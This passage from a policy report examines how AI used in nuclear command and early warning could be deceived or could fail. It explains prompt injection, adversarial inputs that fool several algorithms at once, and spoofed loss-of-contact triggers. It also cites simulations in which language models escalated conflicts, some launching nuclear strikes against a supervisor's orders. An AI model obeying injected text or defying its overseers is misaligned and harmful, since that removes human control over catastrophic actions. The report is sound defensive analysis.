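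The name "prompt injection" comes from an older attack, SQL injection, in which a hacker types database commands into a field such as a web form. Programmers can prevent that by making the database treat everything in the form as data. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. An expert at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explained that a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether its operator or a stranger wrote it.

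The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" and says no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. The centre therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate it the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

This attack requires less access than any of the others, because the attacker only has to write something that the model will read. Intelligence agencies collect foreign messages and broadcasts, so their adversaries write much of the material. Lies can mislead both a model and a human analyst, but a model may also obey an order it finds in someone else's email, which an analyst is unlikely to do.

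Prompt injection threatens AI assessments that use text, and especially AI recommendations. The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model only writes summaries, the attack can make them misleading. The NCSC warns that if the model can also operate other software, the attacker may be able to use that software through it.

Officers might have trouble recognising a manipulated recommendation, because language models can give reckless advice even without interference. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Both experiments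 were simulations with general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence of how often a purpose-built military system would err.

### Would several algorithms catch the error?

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against mistakes by requiring several algorithms "of differing design" to agree on each assessment. If the algorithms disagreed, a person would have to step in. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. They also note that none of the roughly three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, which they credit to the weapons' redundant safety features.

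The safeguard works well against independent errors. If three algorithms are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

An attacker, however, looks for inputs that fool all three algorithms at once. Suppose that inputs that fool the first algorithm also fool each of the other two half the time, independently. All three then fail in a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) of such cases.

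If an attacker can prepare ten different inputs, each with a 25 per cent chance of fooling all three algorithms, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Adding algorithms helps only slowly, and the designers would need 21 of them to get back to one in a million.

The figure of one half is invented, and the radar simulations suggest that the real figure would vary greatly between models. The attacker's chances also depend on whether he has copies of the algorithms, which would let him test inputs in private and discard those that fail. Otherwise he has to experiment on the real system, where each failed attempt may cause a disagreement that alerts the operators.

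The three algorithms' errors also might not be independent, since one attack could cause a common-mode failure. If they all learned from the same records, one set of poisoned examples could affect all of them. If they all use data from the same satellite, a good enough forgery will fool all three, however different their designs.

Research on language models shows that models developed separately can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for a safeguard that relies on separately developed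 models, because it would presumably use the best ones available.

Checking the algorithms in pairs can also understate the risk that they will all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3 per cent. Chen attributes the difference to causes that affect all the models at once.

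With only 17 problems that all 67 models failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures. Even so, the models' errors could not have been fully independent. If they had been, and each model had been wrong half the time, all 67 would have failed together less than once in a hundred billion billion problems.

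Neither study involved anyone trying to deceive the models, and engineers could make warning algorithms differ more than these language models do, so the studies cannot provide a failure rate for missile warning. But they suggest that Lowther and McGiffin would have to measure how often their algorithms fail together, because different designs alone would not justify the figure of one in a million.

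The rule that all the algorithms must agree is another weakness, because an attacker who wants to block retaliation needs to fool only one of them. The system would then hand the decision to a person, although the automatic mode is meant for a crisis in which people may be too slow to respond.

If the designers let two out of three algorithms decide, a launch would be harder to block but a false launch would be easier to cause, so the two halves of the always/never requirement conflict here too. In the example above, the input that fools the first algorithm would fool at least one of the others 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for fooling both.

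### When silence is the trigger

Lowther and McGiffin trace the dead hand to the "dead man switch" on early electric trams, a fail-safe that stopped the tram if the driver collapsed. A false trigger would only delay the passengers. They also describe a "fail-fatal" version on early B-52 bombers, which was meant to detonate the nuclear bombs if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. A nuclear dead hand is more like the bomber's switch, because a false trigger could start a war.

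If loss of contact with the leaders triggers an automated system, anyone who can cause that loss can help trigger the system, even without launch codes. The system can use codes to check that a message is genuine, but not to determine why no message has arrived. Hacking, jamming, a severed cable and a loose circuit card can all cause the same loss of contact.

The attacker could also be a third party, such as a terrorist group or another government, that wants two nuclear powers to fight each other. It might cut one side's communications during a crisis. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter it, because the system would retaliate against the other nuclear power. A simple trigger also lacks a person's ability to question who caused the outage.

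In most accounts, Perimeter can launch only if the leaders have activated it, contact has been lost, there are signs of nuclear explosions, and a crew sends the order. A system that launched after loss of contact alone would be far easier to set off.

An attacker who cut communications would weaken even a system that acts only when several conditions are met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing contact with the leaders by accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sensors will falsely report nuclear explosions. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million. An attacker who cuts contact raises it to 1 in 10,000 and also prevents the leaders from telling the crew that no attack has taken place.

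The conditions may not be independent, either. A large earthquake or heavy conventional bombing near a command post could both damage communication cables and shake seismic sensors. Sensors that detect the light or radiation of a nuclear explosion would help rule out these causes, but not a deception in which a third party set off a real nuclear bomb and cut the communication links at the same time.

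Cutting off a national leadership would be much harder than cutting one link, because the attacker would have to block every route for as long as the system waits before acting. Designers can make this harder by lengthening the wait. A dead hand that responds only after an attack has less need for speed, so a longer wait has relatively little downside.

An attacker who had killed the leaders might also fake the signal that shows they are alive, and so prevent retaliation. Strict authentication would make the signal harder to forge, but it would also be more likely to reject a genuine signal damaged in transmission, which the system would then treat as silence.

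The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to incoming weapons, so a loss of communications alone would not trigger it. But a loss of communications might prevent a president who learned that an attack warning was false from switching the system back to manual.

### How far the defences go

The most familiar defence is to isolate the system and protect its networks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", attacks on AI. It also warns that the Air Force cannot test for every vulnerability. Isolation makes it harder to alter a model, corrupt its records or steal a copy to practise attacks on. It does not stop false signals from reaching the sensors, because a warning satellite has to watch the adversary's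 territory, where the adversary controls what is visible.

Lowther and McGiffin would also use only narrow models. A model that only classifies infrared signals cannot follow instructions hidden in an email. However, they list natural language processing as a potentially useful technique, so the risk would return if their system analysed text. Narrowness makes a model easier to test, but it does not prevent adversarial examples. The radar models that Lemeire and colleagues fooled had only one task, identifying vehicles.

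Engineers can make a model more robust by training it on altered inputs with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that this helped somewhat but that no complete solution existed. They concluded that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) proposes a version for infrared detectors that accounts for how objects give off heat.

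Another option is to build a separate detector for altered inputs. Zimmer and colleagues built one for their own flashlight attack, and it scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Both methods work best against attacks that the defenders expect. An attacker who learns about the defence can look for an input that gets past it.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. It suits simple rules. For example, engineers could try to prove that software never sends a launch order unless a particular signal has arrived from a person. For some models, they can also prove that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the answer. Hays mentions a Pentagon research programme, Assured Autonomy, that aims to certify how AI systems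 behave in hostile or unfamiliar conditions.

Deciding what to prove is harder, because nobody can write down exactly which sensor readings mean that a nuclear attack is under way. A proof about the software also doesn't show that its data is genuine, so a fully verified program could still accept perfectly forged data. Hidden triggers are difficult to rule out as well. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

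Physically different sensors are the best protection against deception. In the earlier example, an input fooled all three algorithms a quarter of the time. Suppose one of the three uses radar instead of infrared data. The attacker's infrared trick doesn't affect it, and it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The two infrared algorithms both fail half the time, so the chance that all three fail drops to 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200. Adding the radar algorithm to the original three instead of replacing one lowers the chance that all four fail to 1 in 400. Without radar, the designers would need to add seven more infrared algorithms to do as well.

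Checking satellites against radar guards against a false warning, but this protection depends on keeping the two streams of data separate. An intruder in the computer that combines them could still falsify the result. Lowther and McGiffin endorse this check, but waiting for the radar uses up some of the time they want automation to save. An automatic system that does not wait loses its best protection against a false warning.

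## Does keeping a human in charge protect against a deceived machine?

A common safeguard proposed against a deceived machine is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take some step before the system can act. People stopped three serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983, which seems to support this approach. But all three were accidents, and in each case people had something to check the faulty machine against. A deliberate attacker would try to take away that means of checking.

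### 1979: test data on the live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario, designed to look realistic, had entered the computers that ran the live warning system.

Officers convened a conference and contacted the stations that operated the satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. They took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president aboard.

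*NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (GAO, 1981) examines the failure. The Air Force has since kept software testing at a separate site, so that test data cannot easily reach the live screens.

### 1980: a failing chip

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the next failure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines.

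Duty officers called NORAD, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens also changed erratically, and the Pentagon's display did not match the one in Nebraska. Commanders concluded within minutes that there was no attack, but engineers traced the fault only after it recurred three days later.

The cause was a failing 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of those zeros into twos, and nothing in the system checked whether the messages had changed on the way.

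One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later secretary of defense. Gates wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. It is uncertain whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

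### 1983: five missiles

The best-known case is also the worst documented, because accounts of it rely mainly on later interviews with Stanislav Petrov and the recollections of one of his superiors. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

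Petrov had little to check the warning against. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile. The ground radars had detected nothing either, but a real missile would not yet have risen above their horizon. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. He reported a false alarm within minutes, though he later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. He told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure.

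Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as genuine. He believed his background as an engineer made a difference, because his colleagues were soldiers trained to follow instructions. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty that night.

### Would the same checks catch a deliberate deception?

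Each of these errors began in one part of the system, and people found it by consulting another part. An attacker who knew this history would try to make the parts agree:

| Alarm | What exposed the error | What an attacker would also have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | The satellite and radar stations had detected no launch | Falsify the stations' data, or intercept the calls to them |
| 1980 | The numbers jumped about and the command posts' screens disagreed | Send the same believable numbers to every screen |
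| 1983 | Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Invent a larger attack, and later supply matching radar tracks |

The 1980 checks would be the easiest to defeat. A faulty chip produces nonsense, but an intruder who controlled the computer supplying every screen could show everyone the same convincing picture. The 1979 check is much stronger, because the attacker would have to compromise several stations that use different equipment. He might not have to compromise them all if he could delay the officers' calls, since six minutes is already most of the time a president might have to decide.

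Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis an officer puts the chance of a real attack that night at 1 in 1,000. The satellites give a false warning on 1 night in 1,000, and so do the radars. Both always detect a real attack.

- If the satellites report an attack and there is no radar data yet, a real attack and a false warning are about equally likely. The chance that the attack is real is about 50 per cent.
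- If the radars independently report the same attack, the chance rises to about 99.9 per cent.
- If one computer supplies both reports, and any false warning it produces appears in both, the second report adds nothing. The chance is still about 50 per cent.

An officer who did not know that the two reports came from the same source would be almost certain of an attack, on evidence no better than a coin toss. Human judgement therefore protects against deception only if the person gets some information by a route the attacker does not control.

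Political context can give an officer reason to doubt a warning of sudden attack when relations are calm, but someone faking a warning can wait for a crisis. Petrov's case offers some reassurance, because he doubted the warning when relations were very bad, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner.

All these checks also began with an alarm. If an intruder hides a real attack, the screens show no warning and nobody has a reason to call the radar stations. Requiring people to approve a launch does not help them notice that a warning is missing.

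### Automation bias

People may also fail to use the evidence they have. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can lead them to follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated cockpit monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, 59 per cent of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those without one. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

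Experience does not necessarily prevent this. In a related experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported. The pilots shut down the engine anyway, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting sign that had never appeared. This result is worrying for missile warning, where people are supposed to look for a second sign before they believe the first.

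*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examines who is most prone to automation bias. The study recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, and how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

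People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on their self-confidence, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described.

This suggests that a short introduction to an AI warning system could make officers trust it more than they should. Petrov, by contrast, knew the satellite system well enough to distrust it. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with nothing at stake. Warning officers have far more training, and the consequences of a mistake might make them more cautious or more eager for guidance.

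A later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), tested more violent decisions. Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed more than 500 people images of enemies and civilians and asked them to decide whom to attack in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so the participants had little evidence of their own. An officer whose only information is a machine's summary would be in a similar position.

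In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence systems misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles, and their crews shot both down, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so lack of time probably contributed as well as misplaced trust in the system.

### Steering a decision from upstream

A president could make every nuclear decision personally and still have little control over the outcome. The president does not see raw sensor data. Computers and officers select what is relevant, interpret it and prepare the options. Anyone who can influence that work may be able to steer the decision without tampering with the launch order.

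Suppose software combines satellite and radar data into one assessment for the officers. An intruder alters it so that when a radar detects no missiles, the software treats the radar as faulty and omits its reading from the summary. The officers see a high-confidence warning and pass it on. The president asks sensible questions, receives honest answers based on the summary, and orders a launch. People carry out every required step, but they never learn that a radar detected no missiles, which might have stopped them.

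The software could also bias the choice of response. It might leave out an option to wait, list the largest strike first, or show a countdown that is too short. In Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, the president could reject the AI's proposed response but would have only minutes to think of another.

AI can mislead the people in charge even without an attacker. Agahi warns that AI assessments could influence decisions without taking account of uncertainty or missing information. She uses a case from conventional war to show the danger of acting on such assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. In 2026 the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in Iran, which greatly shortened the work. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bad intelligence can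 cause a strike like this without AI, but faster analysis leaves less time to find the mistake.

Staff officers have always summarised information for presidents, and they can be wrong or have an agenda. But a president can ask an officer how sure he is and what he left out. Officers may also disagree with each other, whereas one altered program could give everyone the same slanted summary.

Formal approval is easy to require and verify, but its value depends on what the person knew. Petrov had the time and knowledge to doubt the computer, but an officer who sees only a single score and has 30 seconds to confirm it would also meet the requirement.

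### When people are the weaker part

People can also be fooled without any machine. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, put its air force on high alert.

AI makes such impersonation easier. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to several officials, including foreign ministers. American officials said the attempt failed. An imitated voice would be less useful for faking a launch order, because crews check orders against sealed codes, but it might persuade an officer that a warning was real or that a radar was out of service.

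An exercise can mislead a person, much as the test scenario misled a computer in 1979. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

Stress can make people misread accurate data. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. People also get tired, and the alarms of June 1980 and September 1983 both came in the middle of the night.

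Well-designed machines could catch some of these mistakes. Even a standard error check, which requires no AI, would have prevented the 1980 alarm. It compares each message with a number calculated from the message's original contents, and rejects the message if the two no longer match.

AI could do more to help officers recognize a false warning. Agahi describes systems that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and others that would check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a fault. The first kind might have raised doubts when sunlight misled Petrov's computer. The second could alert officers to a failing sensor while they still had time to consult another.

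These tools are better at catching accidental errors than deception, since forged data can match a known missile's signature and the patterns that the fault detector classifies as normal. Even so, a false warning would have to fool both the machine and the officers, so the combination could be safer than either alone. That advantage disappears if the officers always accept the machine's output.

An intruder could also make a machine that looks for false alarms dismiss a real attack. Officers therefore need to see why the machine marked a warning as doubtful, as well as the original sensor readings.

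### What American policy promises

American policy has promised human control in several forms since 2022, and the wording affects how well each one deals with the upstream problem.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise is among the broadest, because the word "informing" extends it to the warnings and advice that come before an order. But the promise does not define which actions are critical. It also does not require the person to have independent information or a minimum time to decide, so an officer could satisfy it by glancing at an AI warning assessment and approving it.

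Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the statement on AI and nuclear safeguards, focuses on the steps after the president decides. The Congressional Research Service quotes three safeguards from it: human action to carry out the president's decision, the functioning of weapons systems, and the "validation of communication from command authorities". AI that helped crews accept a forged order would weaken validation. But a false warning that led the president to give a genuine order would leave all three safeguards intact.

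The advocacy group Encode, which helped draft the section, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode also says the section "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. That claim is too strong, because the section states only that AI "should not" weaken certain safeguards.

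In March 2025 General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the posture review's promise to the Senate almost word for word. Hays quotes his further assurance that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This makes clear who would be responsible for a decision, but that person could still be misled. In the same statement Cotton mentioned opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so he saw no conflict between the promise and wider use of AI.

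In 2026 Strategic Command promised that AI would not replace human decision-making in advising on and executing nuclear orders. The promise covers advice as well as the launch itself, so it would rule out software as the president's only adviser. But AI can shape advice without replacing the adviser, for example when a general reads the president a recommendation generated by AI. It is also unclear whether "advising" includes assessing missile warnings, which the word "informing" in the earlier promise more naturally covers.

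A later commander or president could change either of Strategic Command's promises more easily than Congress could repeal section 1638, but the law covers less of the process that leads to a decision.

### The 2027 defence bill

Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that includes one. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon to use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

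This is stronger than the earlier policies because it prohibits something outright. It also defines autonomy broadly enough to include automatic actions, so it could apply to a dead hand that followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. However, other parts of the section make its reach less certain:

- The ban gives way if another law provides otherwise.
- The section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human action. A lawyer might argue that a dead hand does not select targets if it only sends an order for a plan that people wrote in peacetime.
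- The section must not prevent the rapid deployment of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis or war, which is when a president would be most likely to want automatic retaliation.
- It describes itself as temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight.

The committee probably did not intend these clauses to permit an automatic launch. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes the ban as categorical. But the ban and the list of systems it covers do not fit together well, and clearer drafting could remove the doubt.

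Even on the broadest reading, the ban would do little about a machine being deceived before the decision to launch. It covers only that decision, so AI could still assess a warning or recommend a response. Liang also points out that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

Senator Gillibrand's bill (2026) classes any use of AI relating to NC3 as "high-consequence", along with decision support in time-sensitive military operations. That would include an AI system that assessed warnings but had no part in launching weapons. By contrast, Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) would prohibit the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, on the grounds that only the president should make that decision.

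Two other sections of the committee's bill may be more useful against deception than the launch ban. One of them, Section 1649, would order the Pentagon to study how AI affects military skills, including whether it leads people to rely on it too much, lose confidence in their own judgement or become less aware of what is happening. The study could include controlled experiments comparing people's performance with and without AI. It could supply the evidence about trained personnel that existing experiments lack, but the section does not require it to test nuclear warning crews.

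Section 1645 would require a strategy against data poisoning and other attempts to manipulate AI. The Pentagon would also have to brief Congress on the extent to which the strategy would let it monitor working systems for signs of tampering in real time. Both sections ask for studies and plans, so any protection would depend on what the Pentagon did with the results.

A section of the House Armed Services Committee's text provides for updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Liang describes the House version as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. The full House passed its bill on 22 July.

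On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on both bills, but its announcement does not mention the launch ban. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day and had not resolved all their differences. The June wording therefore shows what the Senate committee wanted but was not yet law.

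## What could reduce the danger without automating the launch decision?

Governments can leave the launch decision to people and still take several steps to reduce the danger of being cut off or deceived. Some make a successful cyberattack less likely, and others make one less disastrous. Pledges to keep humans in control do neither for the systems in use today, but they restrain automation.

| Measure | Makes a successful cyberattack less likely? | Reduces the consequences? | Restrains automation? |
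|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fail-safe reviews | Yes, if engineers repair the flaws | Partly | Only if reviewers examine AI |
| Simple backups and separate networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ending launch under attack | No | Yes | No, but it removes one reason to automate |
| Pledges not to hack NC3 | Yes, if governments keep them | No | No |
| Crisis communication lines | No | Yes | No |
| Pledges of human control | No | Not in today's systems | Yes |
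| Disarmament | No | Yes | Yes, once no weapons remain |

### Independent reviews

A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022.

Such a review differs from the yearly assessment of NC3's resilience to cyberattack, which Congress assigned to the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. Those commanders have the best access to the system, but they are partly judging their own work. Outsiders have less reason to assume that a safeguard works. They can also follow a warning or an order through every organisation that handles it, and might find a weakness that each organisation thought another had fixed.

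Blair's account of the Navy's radio network suggests that investigations can reduce the danger. If he was right, investigators found the electronic back door in the 1990s, before anyone was known to have used it, and the Navy changed its procedures.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for reviews that cover AI in every country with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central to decisions. The organisation argues that AI may undermine all three. It also wants reviewers to look beyond NC3, because AI used in intelligence analysis or targeting can influence what leaders believe about an attack.

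Reviews cost little compared with satellites, but they go out of date, since a supplier might update a model several times before the next one. The Pentagon could require a new review after every major software change, though that would further delay security fixes. Reviewers also cannot force anyone to make repairs, and their findings on NC3 would probably be classified, so the public could not check whether the repairs had been made.

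### Backups that fail for different reasons

A backup helps most against hackers if it shares as little as possible with the equipment it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch order can travel by three routes and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of blocking each one. His chance of blocking all three is then 0.1 per cent. If all three use the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that he knows a flaw that lets him block them all at once, his chance rises to about 5 per cent.

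- With these three routes, he has about a 5.1 per cent chance of stopping the order.
- A fourth route with the same software lowers his chance only to about 5.0 per cent.
- A fourth route without that software lowers it to about 0.5 per cent, even if he is just as likely to block that route separately.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore recommend keeping some non-digital equipment, reducing complexity and using a wider range of suppliers. In 2017 the Defense Science Board similarly proposed that the United States make sure a "thin line" of its most important nuclear and conventional strike systems could keep working through a cyberattack.

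A simple backup radio link that carries only short coded orders could not be used to send crews a new plan or to report to the president which missiles had survived. Crews would have to practise with it regularly, or it might fail when they needed it. It would also add another route for an improper order, so it would need codes and checks as strict as those on the main links.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks removes some of the routes attackers could use to reach nuclear systems. It also reduces the risk that an attack on conventional forces will look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, warns in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that if the networks are joined, someone who misconfigures software meant for conventional operations could cause the accidental use of a nuclear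 weapon, even without a cyberattack.

Complete separation would be expensive and would make nuclear and conventional operations harder to coordinate. If the nuclear network had only a few central hubs, it would also give attackers the clear target that Schneider warned about. Separation would need regular checks to last, since Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer expect that keeping out unintended connections would take sustained effort.

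A more limited rule could avoid some of these costs. Conventional and nuclear forces could share warning satellites, while launch orders would travel over dedicated equipment. An attack on a shared satellite could still frighten the government that relied on it, but it would not block a launch order.

### Giving up launch under attack

A false warning is most dangerous when a president has only minutes to act on it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that no plausible improvement in cybersecurity would let leaders ignore the possibility of false data, so more time to decide "may be the only way to compensate".

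*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) traces the American option of launching under attack to 1979. Planners feared that a surprise Soviet strike would destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. They allowed five minutes of a 30-minute flight for the launch, which left 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and deciding.

Whether it makes sense to fire in that time depends on how sure the president can be. Suppose that launching on a false warning would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles by waiting during a real attack. If p is the chance that the warning is real, launching at once is the better choice only when:

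p × 1 > (1 − p) × 100

This requires p to be above about 99 per cent. In the earlier example of an officer judging a warning, p is about 99.9 per cent if matching reports come from independent satellites and radars, but about 50 per cent if they all come from one hacked computer. A president who can't tell which is the case should wait.

The main objection to waiting is that the United States could lose its silo missiles and its leaders. Falcone and colleagues reply that hundreds of the silo missiles would probably survive a first strike, according to simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. These results depend on assumptions about how many warheads an enemy fires and how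 accurate they are, and China's larger arsenal could change the results. But even if the simulations overestimate how many silo missiles would survive, the submarines would still be at sea.

An enemy who was sure the United States would not launch on warning might also find a first strike more attractive, which is why American policy is vague about this. A president could secretly decide never to launch on warning, but officers would keep training for a fast decision.

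#### Ordering retaliation with a delay

Admiral James Winnefeld, a former head of NORAD, proposed a compromise called "decide under attack". When warned of an attack, the president could order retaliation to begin after a set time. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's study group discussed a delay of ten hours. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the order would stand if the president died, so killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation.

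Members of the study group disagreed about the idea, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer list several objections:

- A president might order a nuclear attack more readily if it could be cancelled.
- The cancellation might fail for technical reasons or because of a mistake in procedure.
- News of the order might leak and provoke another country to strike first.
- A dead president could not adjust the response to the damage, and it is legally unclear whether the order would still be valid.

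The delayed order also resembles a dead hand in that silence from the president leads to a launch. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fake a warning on several systems, wait for the president to give the order, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that the delay would give the president time to find another way to send the cancellation, and that most communication routes would still work because no bombs had fallen.

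That reply is fairly strong. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance each hour of keeping every route closed, and the hours were independent, he would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping them closed for ten hours. But the hours might not be independent, because an attacker who succeeded in the first hour might have found a flaw that engineers could not fix that day. It would be safer for the order to take effect only after officers had confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil, which should be easy to do within ten hours. A faked warning alone could then not start a war. Some members of the study group suggested requiring this kind of confirmation and also requiring that the attacker be identified.

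The United States could give up launch under attack without any other country's agreement. This would make it less likely to start a war by mistake, even if Russia didn't believe the change was real. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, which would also reduce the danger from a false warning in Moscow or Beijing. Giving up launch under attack would also weaken Lowther and McGiffin's argument for automation, which is mostly about the shortage of time.

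### Promises not to hack one another

Governments could promise not to break into one another's NC3. Keeping that promise would leave fewer intrusions for a frightened government to misread. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend working towards such a norm, though they say a pledge covering shared communication systems would be "essentially impossible to verify".

Network intrusions are harder to monitor than missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can count launchers, but access to a network can't be photographed, and a government that let foreign inspectors search its NC3 for intruders would be showing them where to break in. Even when defenders find an intruder, they may not know which country was responsible.

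It would also be hard to agree on what the promise covered. If China listed the satellites and cables that carry its nuclear orders, it would give other countries a list of targets. Without a list, a hacker attacking a Chinese military network could not be sure he was keeping the promise.

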